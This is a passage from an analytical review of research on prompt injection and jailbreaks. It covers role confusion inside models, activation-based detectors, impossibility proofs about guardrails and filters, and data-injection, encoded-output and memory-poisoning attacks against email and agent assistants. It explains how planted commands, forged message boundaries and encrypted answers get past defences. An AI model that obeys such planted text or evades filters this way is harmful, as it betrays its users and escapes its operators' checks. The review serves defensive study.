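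The same account reports that most closed frontier models can now resist the imitation of reasoning. The researchers think these models do so by treating text in that style as unreliable, including their own reasoning, and not by recognising its true source. This explanation rests on what the closed models write, since outsiders can't probe them. The researchers consider this response a safety problem in itself, because a model that treats its own reasoning as unreliable may not act on it, and people who read the reasoning then learn less about what the model will do. They also mention that, even without an attacker, Anthropic's Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one.

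### Shortcuts in learning roles

A year earlier, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Illusion of Role Separation* whether training against injections teaches a model to distinguish roles. They took a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on data in the style of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy and gave it system prompts that restricted what it could discuss. One told a financial assistant not to give specific investment advice. They then added a sentence lifting the restriction, either in the user's message, where it should have no effect, or in the system prompt, where the model should obey it.

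The original model refused 100 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74 per cent when it was in the system prompt. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8 and 99.2 per cent respectively. The training had made the model less sensitive to where the sentence came from. It would still do very well on a normal security test, because such tests put the attack only in the untrusted section.

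Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to see what models learn when they can't memorise attacks. Each example combined a task in the system prompt with a user message that could be read either as material for the task or as a separate request. The correct response always treated the message as material. After training, the model resisted real attacks considerably better. Its resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 4 to 33 per cent.

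But swapping the contents of the two sections hardly changed the model's responses. It had learned to perform certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, whichever section they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this shortcut and raised resistance to the extraction attacks to 96 per cent.

The researchers then found another shortcut by putting general remarks before the task in the system prompt, as developers often do. The model's success on one test fell from 100 per cent to below 50. The same remarks did much less damage when they came after the task. Meaningless tokens before the task also caused the model to fail, so the content of the remarks was not the main problem. The model was treating whatever came nearest the start of the input as authoritative. This fits the system scores that Ye and colleagues later found in GPT-OSS-20B. Similarly, the SecAlign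 model kept suggesting video titles because that instruction had come first.

More varied training data can remove each shortcut once someone has found it, but Wang and colleagues expect others to appear. They suspect that role tags are a weak signal compared with position, because models see few such tags in pretraining. Their remedy is to make the boundary more noticeable through the position numbers that attention uses to keep track of word order. If $j$ is a token's normal position, its new position is

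$$p_j = \begin{cases} j & \text{in the system prompt} \\ j + d & \text{in the user message} \end{cases}$$

With $d = 512$, if the system prompt ends at position 8, the user message starts at position 521 instead of 9. The words within each section stay in the same order, and an attacker can't change the position numbers because the software assigns them.

The researchers trained the model with this gap on the original 2,300 examples. It then resisted 62 per cent of the extraction attacks, compared with 33 per cent without the gap and 35 per cent when they fine-tuned the role markers instead. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, resistance rose from 70 to 92 per cent. The gains were smaller on attacks that tried to take over the task, at 4 percentage points for Llama and 13 for Gemma, and Llama did slightly worse on one set of attacks. The gap had little effect on ordinary use.

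When the software marked the boundary more strongly, both models learned different habits from the same examples, which suggests that they can use information about where text comes from. ASIDE's rotation of data tokens relies on a similar idea. However, Wang and colleagues tested only two roles, while an agent's input alternates between instructions and outside text many times.

### Detecting an injection from the activations

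A separate line of research has found injections remarkably easy to detect inside a model. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for what they call task drift, a departure from the user's task caused by outside text. For the email assistant, their method would run the model once on the user's request alone and once with Dana's email added. It would then compare the activation of the last token in each input:

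$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(\text{request} + \text{email}) - h_\ell(\text{request})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. In both runs, the input ends with an instruction to list the requests the model is about to carry out, although the researchers later found that this instruction may not be necessary.

They trained a linear classifier on these differences, using documents with and without planted commands. On six models, its AUC was above 0.99. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random document with a planted command higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The test documents included jailbreaks and malicious commands, which were absent from the training data. The classifier also distinguished a question put to the model as an instruction from the same question occurring naturally in a passage, so it seems to respond more to what the model treats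 as a request than to particular words.

This shows that the model represents that a new task has arrived, but not that it represents who set the task. The software has a record of where the email begins and runs the model with and without the email, so the software itself supplies the provenance. The model could clearly represent Dana's command and still attribute it to the user. The results of Abdelnabi and colleagues are therefore compatible with role confusion and suggest a practical use for activations even in a model that confuses roles.

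*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) compares five methods of this general kind. Both authors work for Operant AI, a security company. They ran 2,000 injections on each of two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and separated successful attacks from failed ones. The table shows how well three of the methods distinguished each group from harmless inputs. PIShield checks for signs that an injection is present, Attention Tracker measures how far attention has moved away from the user's task, and the role probe measures how much the outside text resembles system text.

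| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

*Figures are AUC.*

PIShield did better on the attacks that failed, perhaps because an obvious injection both leaves a clear trace and is easy for the model to reject. The role probe did better on the attacks that succeeded, as the theory of role confusion predicts, though the difference on Gemma was small. This result supports the theory but does not replicate Ye and colleagues' work, because they measured resemblance to user text, while Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to system text. Gupta and Tembey caution that the wording, length or type of the attacks could explain some of the differences.

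Misperception can't be the only cause of successful injections. Gupta and Tembey describe a study by Dong and colleagues of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The study examined 634 steps in which the agent had met an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47 per cent of them, the model explicitly described the risk and then took an action that did nothing to guard against it. Recognising more accurately who wrote the command would not have helped much in those cases, because the model had already identified the danger.

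High detection scores also need checking for shortcuts. According to Gupta and Tembey, Li and colleagues found that one injection probe's near-perfect score could be due to the length, position or visual appearance of the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues had tried to rule out length by testing on longer documents, but a probe, like a model, can learn misleading patterns from its training examples.

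### An incapacity or a learned habit

The findings fit a learned habit of relying on style and position better than an inability to use the tags. In normal text, style and position usually agree with the tag, so a model that relies on them is nearly always right, and training does little to make it rely on the tag instead. Models' behaviour has changed when researchers strengthened the signal or changed the training examples. The tags also measurably affect the activations, even when style outweighs them.

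This confusion persisted in both GPT-OSS models even though OpenAI had trained them to rank their roles. Users' messages placed under a tool tag still scored over 85 per cent as user text. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only adds to the attacks it recognises. If the probes identified a user-like command under a tool tag as tool text in a model such as SecAlign or ASIDE, and that model also resisted adaptive attacks, it would be hard to maintain that language models are incapable of telling the roles apart.

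The researchers call the cause "structural", but they list as an open question how design and training could separate the roles cleanly. Ye was more pessimistic in July 2026, when he told MIT Technology Review that the problem may be unsolvable. He may be right, but his measurements cover only four existing models, so they can't rule out that a model could learn to put the tag first.

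## What the impossibility proofs establish

A mathematical proof covers everything that meets its premises, including models nobody has built yet. It could therefore show what a future model will be able to do, which probing four existing models can't. Since 2023, several groups have published proofs that some kind of defence against injections or jailbreaks can never be complete. The proofs start from very different premises, and some establish much less than their conclusions suggest.

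### A security property about rewording

In a June 2026 preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar argue that no model can perfectly prevent prompt injection if it processes trusted and untrusted text through the same representations. This would make the weakness inherent in all such models.

Their theorem concerns a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control. Let $s$ be the trusted instructions, $u$ the untrusted text, and $Y(s,u)$ the probabilities of everything the model might do next. $\Pi$ keeps only the control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. The property requires, for every $s$, that

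$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi\,Y(s,u) = \Pi\,Y(s,u')$$

where $u \equiv u'$ means that two texts have the same content for the task. The researchers interpret this narrowly, as texts that differ only in encoding. One text might use look-alike characters, for example, or end in a string of meaningless tokens. If Dana's email exists in two such versions, the probability that the assistant forwards mail must be exactly the same for both.

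Pant and colleagues call this property the minimum that a secure agent needs, since otherwise an attacker could change what the agent does just by changing the encoding. But the developer of an email assistant wants a different property, which is that the model doesn't obey commands in emails. A model could obey every such command, however encoded, and still have the property Pant and colleagues describe. It could also lack their property without ever obeying a command, for instance if it refused slightly more often when an odd encoding made an email hard to read. A proof that no model has their property would therefore not prove that every model is open to injection, although the preprint draws that conclusion as a corollary.

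### Guessing the source of a vector

The first step of the proof asks how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by inspecting a vector inside the model. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

$$P = \frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If TV is 0.98, the guesser is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

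Suppose a language had only two words, and instructions used "summarise" 60 per cent of the time and "email" 40 per cent, while data used "summarise" 10 per cent of the time and "email" 90 per cent. TV is half the sum of the differences, or 0.5, so the error is 25 per cent. The best strategy is to guess "instruction" for "summarise" and "data" for "email", which is wrong for 40 per cent of instructions and 10 per cent of data.

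The researchers compared the vocabulary of published collections of system prompts with that of 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5 and 82.3 per cent of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the tokeniser. The two distributions shared 0.52 to 0.55 of their probability (equal to 1 − TV), so even the best guesser would misjudge the source of a single random token 26 or 27 per cent of the time.

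This is correct, but a model doesn't have to judge each token alone, because it receives the whole sequence, including the role tags. If the software prevents Dana from typing a reserved tag, a short program can read the sequence from the start and label every token with its true source. Pant and colleagues object that attackers can forge tags because tags belong to the same vocabulary as ordinary words. That is true of an application that carelessly assembles its prompt as raw text, but not of a hosted service.

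The formula could still matter deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects the text before it. But there the researchers assume, rather than prove, that the two distributions overlap, and they support the assumption with a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 texts from each source, averaged the activations over each text, and measured the distance between the two groups at five layers. The distance, computed as maximum mean discrepancy, was 0.61 at the input, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31.

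They conclude that the model partly separates the two sources and then loses some of that separation. However, maximum mean discrepancy differs from total variation, and two groups that never overlap can still have a small discrepancy if they lie close together. The groups also contained different texts, so the figures mix the effect of the source with that of subject and style. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the same passages under different tags, and their probes could identify the tags.

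Even if the overlap is real, $P$ measures how often an ideal classifier would err, not how often an attack would succeed. A model could misclassify a few vectors and still treat the email as data, or classify them all correctly and still follow the command.

### From "no guarantee" to "failure"

The second step, control-path exposure, is that untrusted text enters the computation that determines the model's actions. This is also correct, since attention gives every token of Dana's email some weight. But text can enter a computation and still be unable to change some features of the output, as with the program that only counts an email's words.

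To connect the two, the researchers add a proposition that, under some further assumptions, almost every change to the relevant activations alters the probabilities of the control decisions. "Almost every" applies to a continuous space of possible changes. An attacker writing text can cause only a countable set of these, and in principle all of them could be exceptions. In practice, a reworded email probably does shift the probabilities a little. But a rise in the chance of forwarding mail from one in a trillion to two in a trillion would violate Semantic-Faithful Control without giving an attacker anything useful.

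The third step is the finite-coverage lemma. A text has infinitely many rewordings and encodings, or at least far too many to list, and training can include only finitely many of them. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. In 2022, Willison made much the same complaint about automated tests.

The lemma is true of anything that learns from examples. A teacher who has checked fifty of a pupil's sums can't be certain that the pupil will get every other sum right, but that doesn't mean the pupil will get one wrong. The researchers make this mistake in the last step of the proof. Having shown that a defence "cannot guarantee" equal behaviour on some unseen encoding, they conclude that the equation "fails" for that encoding. Their premises support only the conclusion that finite training can't by itself certify a model as safe. The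 model may still be safe, and someone might establish that by other means, such as analysing its weights.

Some existing models do fail. Pant and colleagues cite the strings produced by GCG, which add no meaning to a harmful request but can turn a refusal into compliance. This is good evidence about the models that researchers have attacked this way. But the theorem fails to extend the conclusion to models that nobody has attacked or even built, which was its purpose.

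The researchers are more careful in their discussion, where they say the result rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention but doesn't make every defence futile. However, they also call prompt injection an "irreducible risk" for models of this kind, which goes beyond what they proved.

### Two models that refused

The preprint also reports a small behavioural test. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B a system prompt for a financial service with strict refusal rules, then tried five well-known kinds of injection. Both models refused all five times, but their answers changed in length, framing and the wording of the refusal. The researchers accept that this doesn't strictly violate their property, because the decision to refuse stayed the same, but they count the changes as evidence that untrusted text reaches the control path.

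The preprint also argues that Llama resists attacks even though its "geometry" is identical to Mistral's, so training must only be patching over a flaw in the architecture. The reported results don't support this. The vocabulary figures for the two models differ (65.7 per cent of prompt tokens shared for Llama, 82.3 per cent for Mistral), and the preprint gives the activation measurement only for Llama. Both models also refused every attack.

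Abliteration removes much of a model's tendency to refuse by editing one direction out of its weights, which suggests that refusal is fragile in the models concerned. But an attacker who can only send an email has no access to the weights, so the technique is little help in judging how vulnerable an email assistant is.

### Designs outside the theorem

Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of architecture from their theorem:

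- Separate encoders process trusted and untrusted text, which meet only through a restricted interface.
- Fixed rules in the attention mechanism block untrusted text from the computations that control actions.
- A program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow, as in CaMeL.

The impossibility proofs also exempt models that attach a permanent source label to every token, and cite ASIDE, which rotates the vectors of data tokens, as an early example. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because an ASIDE model still mixes the rotated data tokens into the same attention computation and still learns how to treat them from finitely many examples. The finite-coverage lemma therefore applies to it too, and ASIDE models do obey some planted instructions. A permanent label identifies a token's source but doesn't guarantee how the model will treat it.

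### The comparison with buffer overflows

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, one of the oldest weaknesses in computer security. A program reserves a fixed amount of memory for an input, such as 64 characters for a name. If the program doesn't check the length, a longer name spills into adjacent memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker can put machine code in the name and overwrite that address so that the processor runs the code. This is possible because most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, a design called the von Neumann architecture. The blog Schneier on Security had already mentioned buffer overflows in May 2024 as another case in which a computer treats data as commands.

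Engineers spent about three decades bringing the problem under control. A US Air Force study warned of it in 1972. In 1998, StackGuard began placing a known value next to the stored address so that a program could detect when an overflow had changed that value. Later systems put programs at random places in memory, and in 2003 AMD introduced the no-execute marking. Attackers found ways around each of these. When processors stopped running injected code, for example, attackers strung together pieces of code already in the program. The most thorough solution has been to write programs in languages such as Java and Rust, which check or restrict every access to memory.

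The researchers expect prompt injection to need a similar series of defences, though they say the analogy isn't part of their formal proof. The history reasonably supports using several defences at once, but it doesn't show that a shared representation makes the weakness permanent. Java and Rust programs run on the same von Neumann computers, with code and data in the same memory. Those languages prevent overflows because a compiler or the running system can enforce rules that every program has to obey. Language models have no equivalent, because no tool can check a model's billions of weights against a rule about whose commands to follow. This is a serious gap in what engineers can verify, but people have closed such gaps before.

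### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is about jailbreaks. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his article in May 2026. In NIST's announcement, he says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". He uses "guardrails" to mean everything that enforces an operator's policy, including training, filters and monitoring.

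His starting point is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin. Imagine a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For some number $n$ and some prompt $x$ that the policy forbids, take the statement

$$T: \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits}$$

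Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one string. But infinitely many prompts are forbidden, because adding harmless text to one makes another. So $T$ is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose a program searches all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of $T$ for some $x$, then outputs that $x$. The program consists of the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write, and a fixed amount of other code. If $n$ is a million, that number takes only 20 bits, so the whole program can be far shorter than a million bits. If the search succeeded, this short program would output $x$, so $T$ would be false and the checker would have accepted a falsehood. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker misses infinitely many truths.

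This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". The truths that the checker misses are about how long a program has to be to print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or would get past a guardrail. Every prompt in the argument is one that the policy already blocks, because Vassilev defines the set that way. The search program needs some way of listing those prompts, so the proof assumes that a program can identify them.

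A simple case shows that the conclusion is also too broad. Suppose a model full of dangerous knowledge sits behind a filter that replaces every answer with tomorrow's weather forecast. This guardrail is finite, and no prompt can defeat it. It also makes the model useless, so a correct theorem would need a premise about how useful the system has to remain, which Vassilev's theorem lacks.

He also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This makes the number of prompts finite, so a long enough list could in principle settle every case. He points out that no organisation could compile such a list. The obstacle is the list's size, however, not a limit of logic. His proof of this version also covers the case where $T$ is false for every forbidden prompt. He counts the theorem as satisfied there because the checker never accepts $T$, but the theorem promises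 a true statement that the checker misses.

The article's informal argument is more persuasive. Guardrails have to interpret language, which is ambiguous. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Vassilev infers that attackers have a practically unlimited number of ways to hide what they want. But one rule can also cover an unlimited number of prompts, as the weather filter does, so this argument isn't a proof either. Still, it explains why a guardrail that leaves a chatbot useful will probably make mistakes.

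If the theorem established what Vassilev says it does, it would support the broadest meaning of "inherent", because he applies it to every system that computes, whatever its architecture. But it would show only that a successful prompt exists. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and he recommends that defenders keep searching for such prompts and updating their guardrails.

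### Filters that judge meaning

In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) make a better argument about filters. They consider a provider that wants to use a filter outside the model to block text based on its meaning, and they present two main results.

The first proof relies on Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that delete files. They could take any program that deletes nothing itself and add a line at the end that deletes a file. The new program would delete a file only if the original finished running. The detector could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do this in general. Chatbots can write programs, so no filter can correctly classify everything they might write.

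Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real inputs and computers are finite. They also say attackers may not be able to find or exploit the cases a filter can't decide. The theorem also only rules out a filter that is always right. A filter that blocked every program it couldn't prove harmless would let nothing dangerous through, though it would also block many harmless programs.

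Their second result does apply to text of limited length. Suppose the filter allows the sentence "the train leaves at noon" and forbids a recipe for a poison. Some reversible code turns the recipe into the sentence about the train. A user who tells the model to answer in that code, and knows how to decode it, can recover the recipe from the sentence. A filter that checks only the answer can't rule this out. To block the recipe in every code, it would have to forbid the sentence about the train and, by the same argument, every other sentence, so it must allow either everything or nothing.

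The example is extreme, because a code that turns a whole recipe into one short sentence would have to contain most of the recipe, so a user who already had the code would learn little. But an attacker can use ordinary encryption, which doesn't depend on knowing the answer in advance. Glukhov and colleagues got GPT-4-turbo to return unsafe answers in encrypted form, which other models didn't recognise as harmful. Glukhov and colleagues also show that two permitted answers are enough to leak any text, because a user can treat one as a 0 and the other as a 1 and ask for the forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests.

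This impossibility result assumes that the model encodes the forbidden answer, so it doesn't apply to a model that reliably refuses. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't cover a filter that reads the user's request along with the answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) extends this line of work, reporting that under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts and filtering answers both face significant computational barriers.

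The result on encoded answers concerns misuse by the user and shows that some attack exists, without giving a success rate. It comes close to the broadest meaning of "inherent" because it doesn't depend on how a language model works. A human censor reading letters in an unknown cipher has the same difficulty. The result also matters for injection. If an injected command made the email assistant send out private data in code, a filter on the wording of outgoing mail might miss it, but a rule that allows only approved recipients would still work.

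### A continuous filter

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower theorem in *The Defense Trilemma* and list its limits clearly. They show that a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it can't at once give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every rewritten prompt safe.

To see why, suppose each prompt is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how dangerous it is, and a prompt is safe if its number is below 0.5. The filter leaves safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. If the filter is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, because its output can't jump at that point. But 0.5 isn't below 0.5, so the filter's output there isn't safe.

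This failure occurs right at the threshold, where it may do little harm. To show that some clearly unsafe prompts get through, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that danger rises steeply enough near the boundary compared with how far the filter can pull a prompt back. They checked the theory with a program that verifies proofs, which is strong evidence that the steps are valid but not that real filters meet the premises, and many don't. For example, a filter that blocks a prompt once a score passes some level isn't continuous. The researchers explicitly exclude such filters, along with training, changes to the architecture, filters on the model's output and human review. The theorem applies to any unsafe output, although the paper's subtitle is about why defences against prompt injection fail. It doesn't support any of the three meanings of "inherent".

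### Behaviours that prompts can bring out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider what happens when training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two parts:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

$\mathbb{P}_-$ is a part that behaves badly, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a part that behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before anyone types a prompt. A prompt changes the weights. If it is much more typical of the bad part than of the good one, the model's continuation comes increasingly from the bad part. After $n$ sentences typical of the bad part, the odds in its favour are roughly

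$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta n}$$

where $\beta$ measures how much evidence each sentence gives, on average, about which part wrote it. Suppose the bad part starts with odds of one in a million and each sentence multiplies them by ten. After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1.

The main theorem uses a score for behaviour that runs from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If the bad part scores $\gamma$ or lower after every possible prompt, then some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The number of sentences it needs is at most

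$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences to the attack (three in the example above). Including instructions to behave well in the system prompt also makes the attack longer without preventing it. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the user must write more to overcome them.

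Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B, using a safety-trained chat model. Nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts. For a behaviour they call agreeableness, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough, and the chat model's behaviour did deteriorate at about that length. A protective system prompt delayed this by roughly one sentence. They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. From this, they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

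This is the only one of the five proofs that comes with a mechanism, a length and an experiment in which the two roughly agree. It depends on the premise that the bad part of the model's distribution keeps behaving badly after every prompt. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but not every distribution contains a part like that. The theorem wouldn't apply to a model that responded well to every prompt, for example. Every language model has a tiny probability of producing a bad sentence, but that isn't enough to satisfy the premise. The researchers leave the question of how well real models fit it to future work.

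The theorem allows any string as a prompt and doesn't distinguish the user's words from text under a tool tag. This makes it a result about jailbreaks. To apply it to Dana's email, one would have to show that sentences in the tool section also count as evidence about which part of the model is writing. If a model had learned to ignore them for this purpose, their $\beta$ would be zero and the bound would no longer apply. The disagreement over injection is about whether training can achieve this, so the theorem can't settle it.

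### Existence and cost

| Work | Attack it concerns | What it establishes | Meaning of "inherent" it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pant and colleagues | Injection and jailbreaks | Finite training can't certify safety; no rate, and no proof that an attack exists | One-channel models, but only as a limit on guarantees |
| Vassilev | Jailbreaks | Some truths about prompts are unprovable; the step to a successful attack is missing | The broadest, if someone supplied that step |
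| Glukhov and colleagues | Jailbreaks | An answer can hide forbidden content from an output filter; no rate | Close to the broadest, for filters that judge meaning |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Any unsafe output | A continuous filter fails for some prompt; no attack success rate | None |
| Wolf and colleagues | Jailbreaks | A successful prompt of limited length exists if the model has a persistently bad part | Present models, through the test on Llama 2 |

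None of these works gives the probability that an attacker will succeed. A system can be very secure even when an attack on it is proven to exist. An attacker could in principle break any cipher with a 128-bit key by trying all $2^{128}$ keys, but people still rely on such ciphers because the search would take far too long. An injection that exists somewhere among all possible emails would be equally harmless if nobody could find it.

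Attackers currently find these vulnerabilities. An attacker with the model's weights needed only about three times as much computation to break a model defended by Shilov and colleagues' attention gates as to break the undefended model. A cipher designer would consider that increase negligible. None of the impossibility proofs rules out a defence that multiplies the attacker's work by a billion, which would satisfy most developers.

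## Would separating instructions from data be enough?

None of the proofs rules out a defence that works in practice. If someone built a perfect one, the user's request alone would determine which steps the email assistant takes. Dana's email could supply details for those steps, such as an amount or a date, but could not add or change a step. The assistant would still be open to some attacks, and it would fail to do some of what its user wants.

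### One invoice, three emails

The user writes, "Pay the invoice Dana has sent, and do what she asks about it." Three versions of Dana's email differ in one sentence.

| Sentence in the email | What the user wants | What the assistant does under perfect separation |
|---|---|---|
| A command, planted by an attacker, to forward the last month's mail to an outside address | To pay Dana and forward nothing | Pays Dana and forwards nothing |
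| A thief's account number, given as Dana's | To pay Dana | Pays the thief |
| A request from Dana to send the receipt to her bookkeeper | To pay Dana and send the receipt | Pays Dana but doesn't send the receipt |

Perfect separation of instructions from data stops the planted command, but it lets the false account number through, because the user ordered the payment and the email only filled in a detail. It also wrongly blocks the receipt, because that step appears only in the email.

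The assistant could still send the receipt to the bookkeeper if it treated Dana's sentence as a fact about what she wants, which the user has told it to act on. But the planted command can pass as the same kind of fact, and it also involves sending something to a person the user has never mentioned. To send the receipt and keep the mail private, the assistant has to work out how much the user meant by "about it". A label showing where the text came from doesn't help, because both sentences would carry the same label.

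### Why the data has to matter

An assistant that ignored the account number in the email would be safe from the thief, but it couldn't pay Dana either. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction in its title with a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool. The number has to influence the transfer, but supplying it doesn't give the tool authority to choose who gets the money.

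Some defences look for attacks by removing the user's request and the outside text in turn, to estimate how much each supports the agent's proposed action. The more of the support comes from outside text, the more the action looks like an attack. Ahad and colleagues tested a measure of this kind on 24 matched cases, in which they moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result without changing the action or the user's permission. All 24 cases then looked more like attacks with both scoring models.

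For comparison, the researchers changed the action to one the user hadn't authorised, such as paying a stranger. These actions scored worse overall than the authorised ones, so the measure does detect something. But on average, the harmless move shifted the score more than removing authorisation did. The researchers constructed the cases themselves and rebuilt the measure from its published description, so the result is better evidence about measuring influence in general than about any particular product.

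They also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to the text that most influenced an action. On 200 matched inputs, it cut the attack success rate from 16 per cent to zero, but the agent's rate of useful work fell from 60 to 28 per cent. The underlying reason, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), is that legitimate evidence also changes what a model does, so a change in behaviour can't identify hostile text.

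### Manipulation without a command

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that attackers don't need to plant instructions. A web page could command an agent shopping for a ticket to ignore cheaper competitors, but it could instead promise a large refund that the owner never intends to pay. The promise contains no command, but it may still lead the agent to buy the wrong ticket.

Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios, with help from a language model, in which an agent's search returned a misleading document. The agent had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 19 models he tested included between 61.7 and 98.3 per cent of the documents, with an average of 88.6 per cent. The average was highest for fake charities, at 99.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for healthcare and 71.4 per cent for finance.

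These figures measure whether a model repeats a falsehood, not whether it takes a harmful action such as sending money to a thief. They would also be more informative alongside the rate at which the same models pass on true documents, since a model that passed on everything would score 100 per cent. Still, a defence that looks for commands would find nothing to remove from a document that contains only false statements.

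Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study a different kind of false data. When an email tool returns a message, the sender's address comes from the mail service and the body comes from whoever wrote it. An attacker can format part of the body so that the model takes it for a separate message from someone the user trusts. The researchers write the agent's input as an instruction $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. If the attacker adds $D_A$ to the untrusted data, a successful attack gives

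$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T,\, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A,\, D_U))$$

where $\|$ means that one text is embedded in the other. The model responds almost as if the attacker's text were trusted data. In an ordinary injection, it would respond as if that text were part of $I$.

Ordinary injections succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of attempts against several agent defences, while the new attacks succeeded in up to 50 per cent. Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the new attacks on products including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

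This is strong evidence that a single boundary between instructions and data is too coarse, but not that the problem is permanent. The mail service has a record of who really sent each message, and finer labels could pass that record to the model. But better labels wouldn't help with the false account number if the thief had broken into Dana's mailbox, because the email would come from her real address and every label would be correct.

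In that case no assistant could do well, however its designers built it. Suppose Dana has really changed banks, and her email about it would be word for word the same as the thief's apart from the account number, which the assistant has never met before and can't check. An assistant with nothing else to go on treats both emails alike and pays with some probability $p$. Its two rates of error are then linked:

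$$P(\text{refuses the real Dana}) + P(\text{pays the thief}) = (1-p) + p = 1$$

A human clerk with only the email would have to make the same calculation. The solution is to get more information, for instance by calling Dana on a number the user already had. This argument applies to every architecture and every kind of training, but only when nothing the assistant can check contains evidence of the lie.

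Some lies have a delayed effect. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes an agent that summarises social media for its user every day. The attacker posts opinions on a topic, hoping they will enter the agent's memory and bias its answer when the user later asks about that topic. The posts don't need to contain a command, and the attacker has no access to the memory itself.

### Authority the user hands over

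People often tell an assistant to act on someone else's words. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "do what Alice asked in her email". An agent that treats the email purely as data can't do what the user asked. A request to pay the latest electricity bill is less extreme, but the agent still has to get the amount and the account from the bill.

Weng and colleagues built a benchmark of 40 such tasks and attacked each in eight ways, using injections written to fit the surrounding material. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the share of the 320 attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

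| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% |
| Telling the model to treat outside text only as data | 33.1% | 90.0% |
| ToolFilter, which allows only the tools that the user's request seems to need | 8.8% | 65.0% |
| MELON, which reruns the task with the request masked and compares the tool calls | 1.6% | 65.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% |

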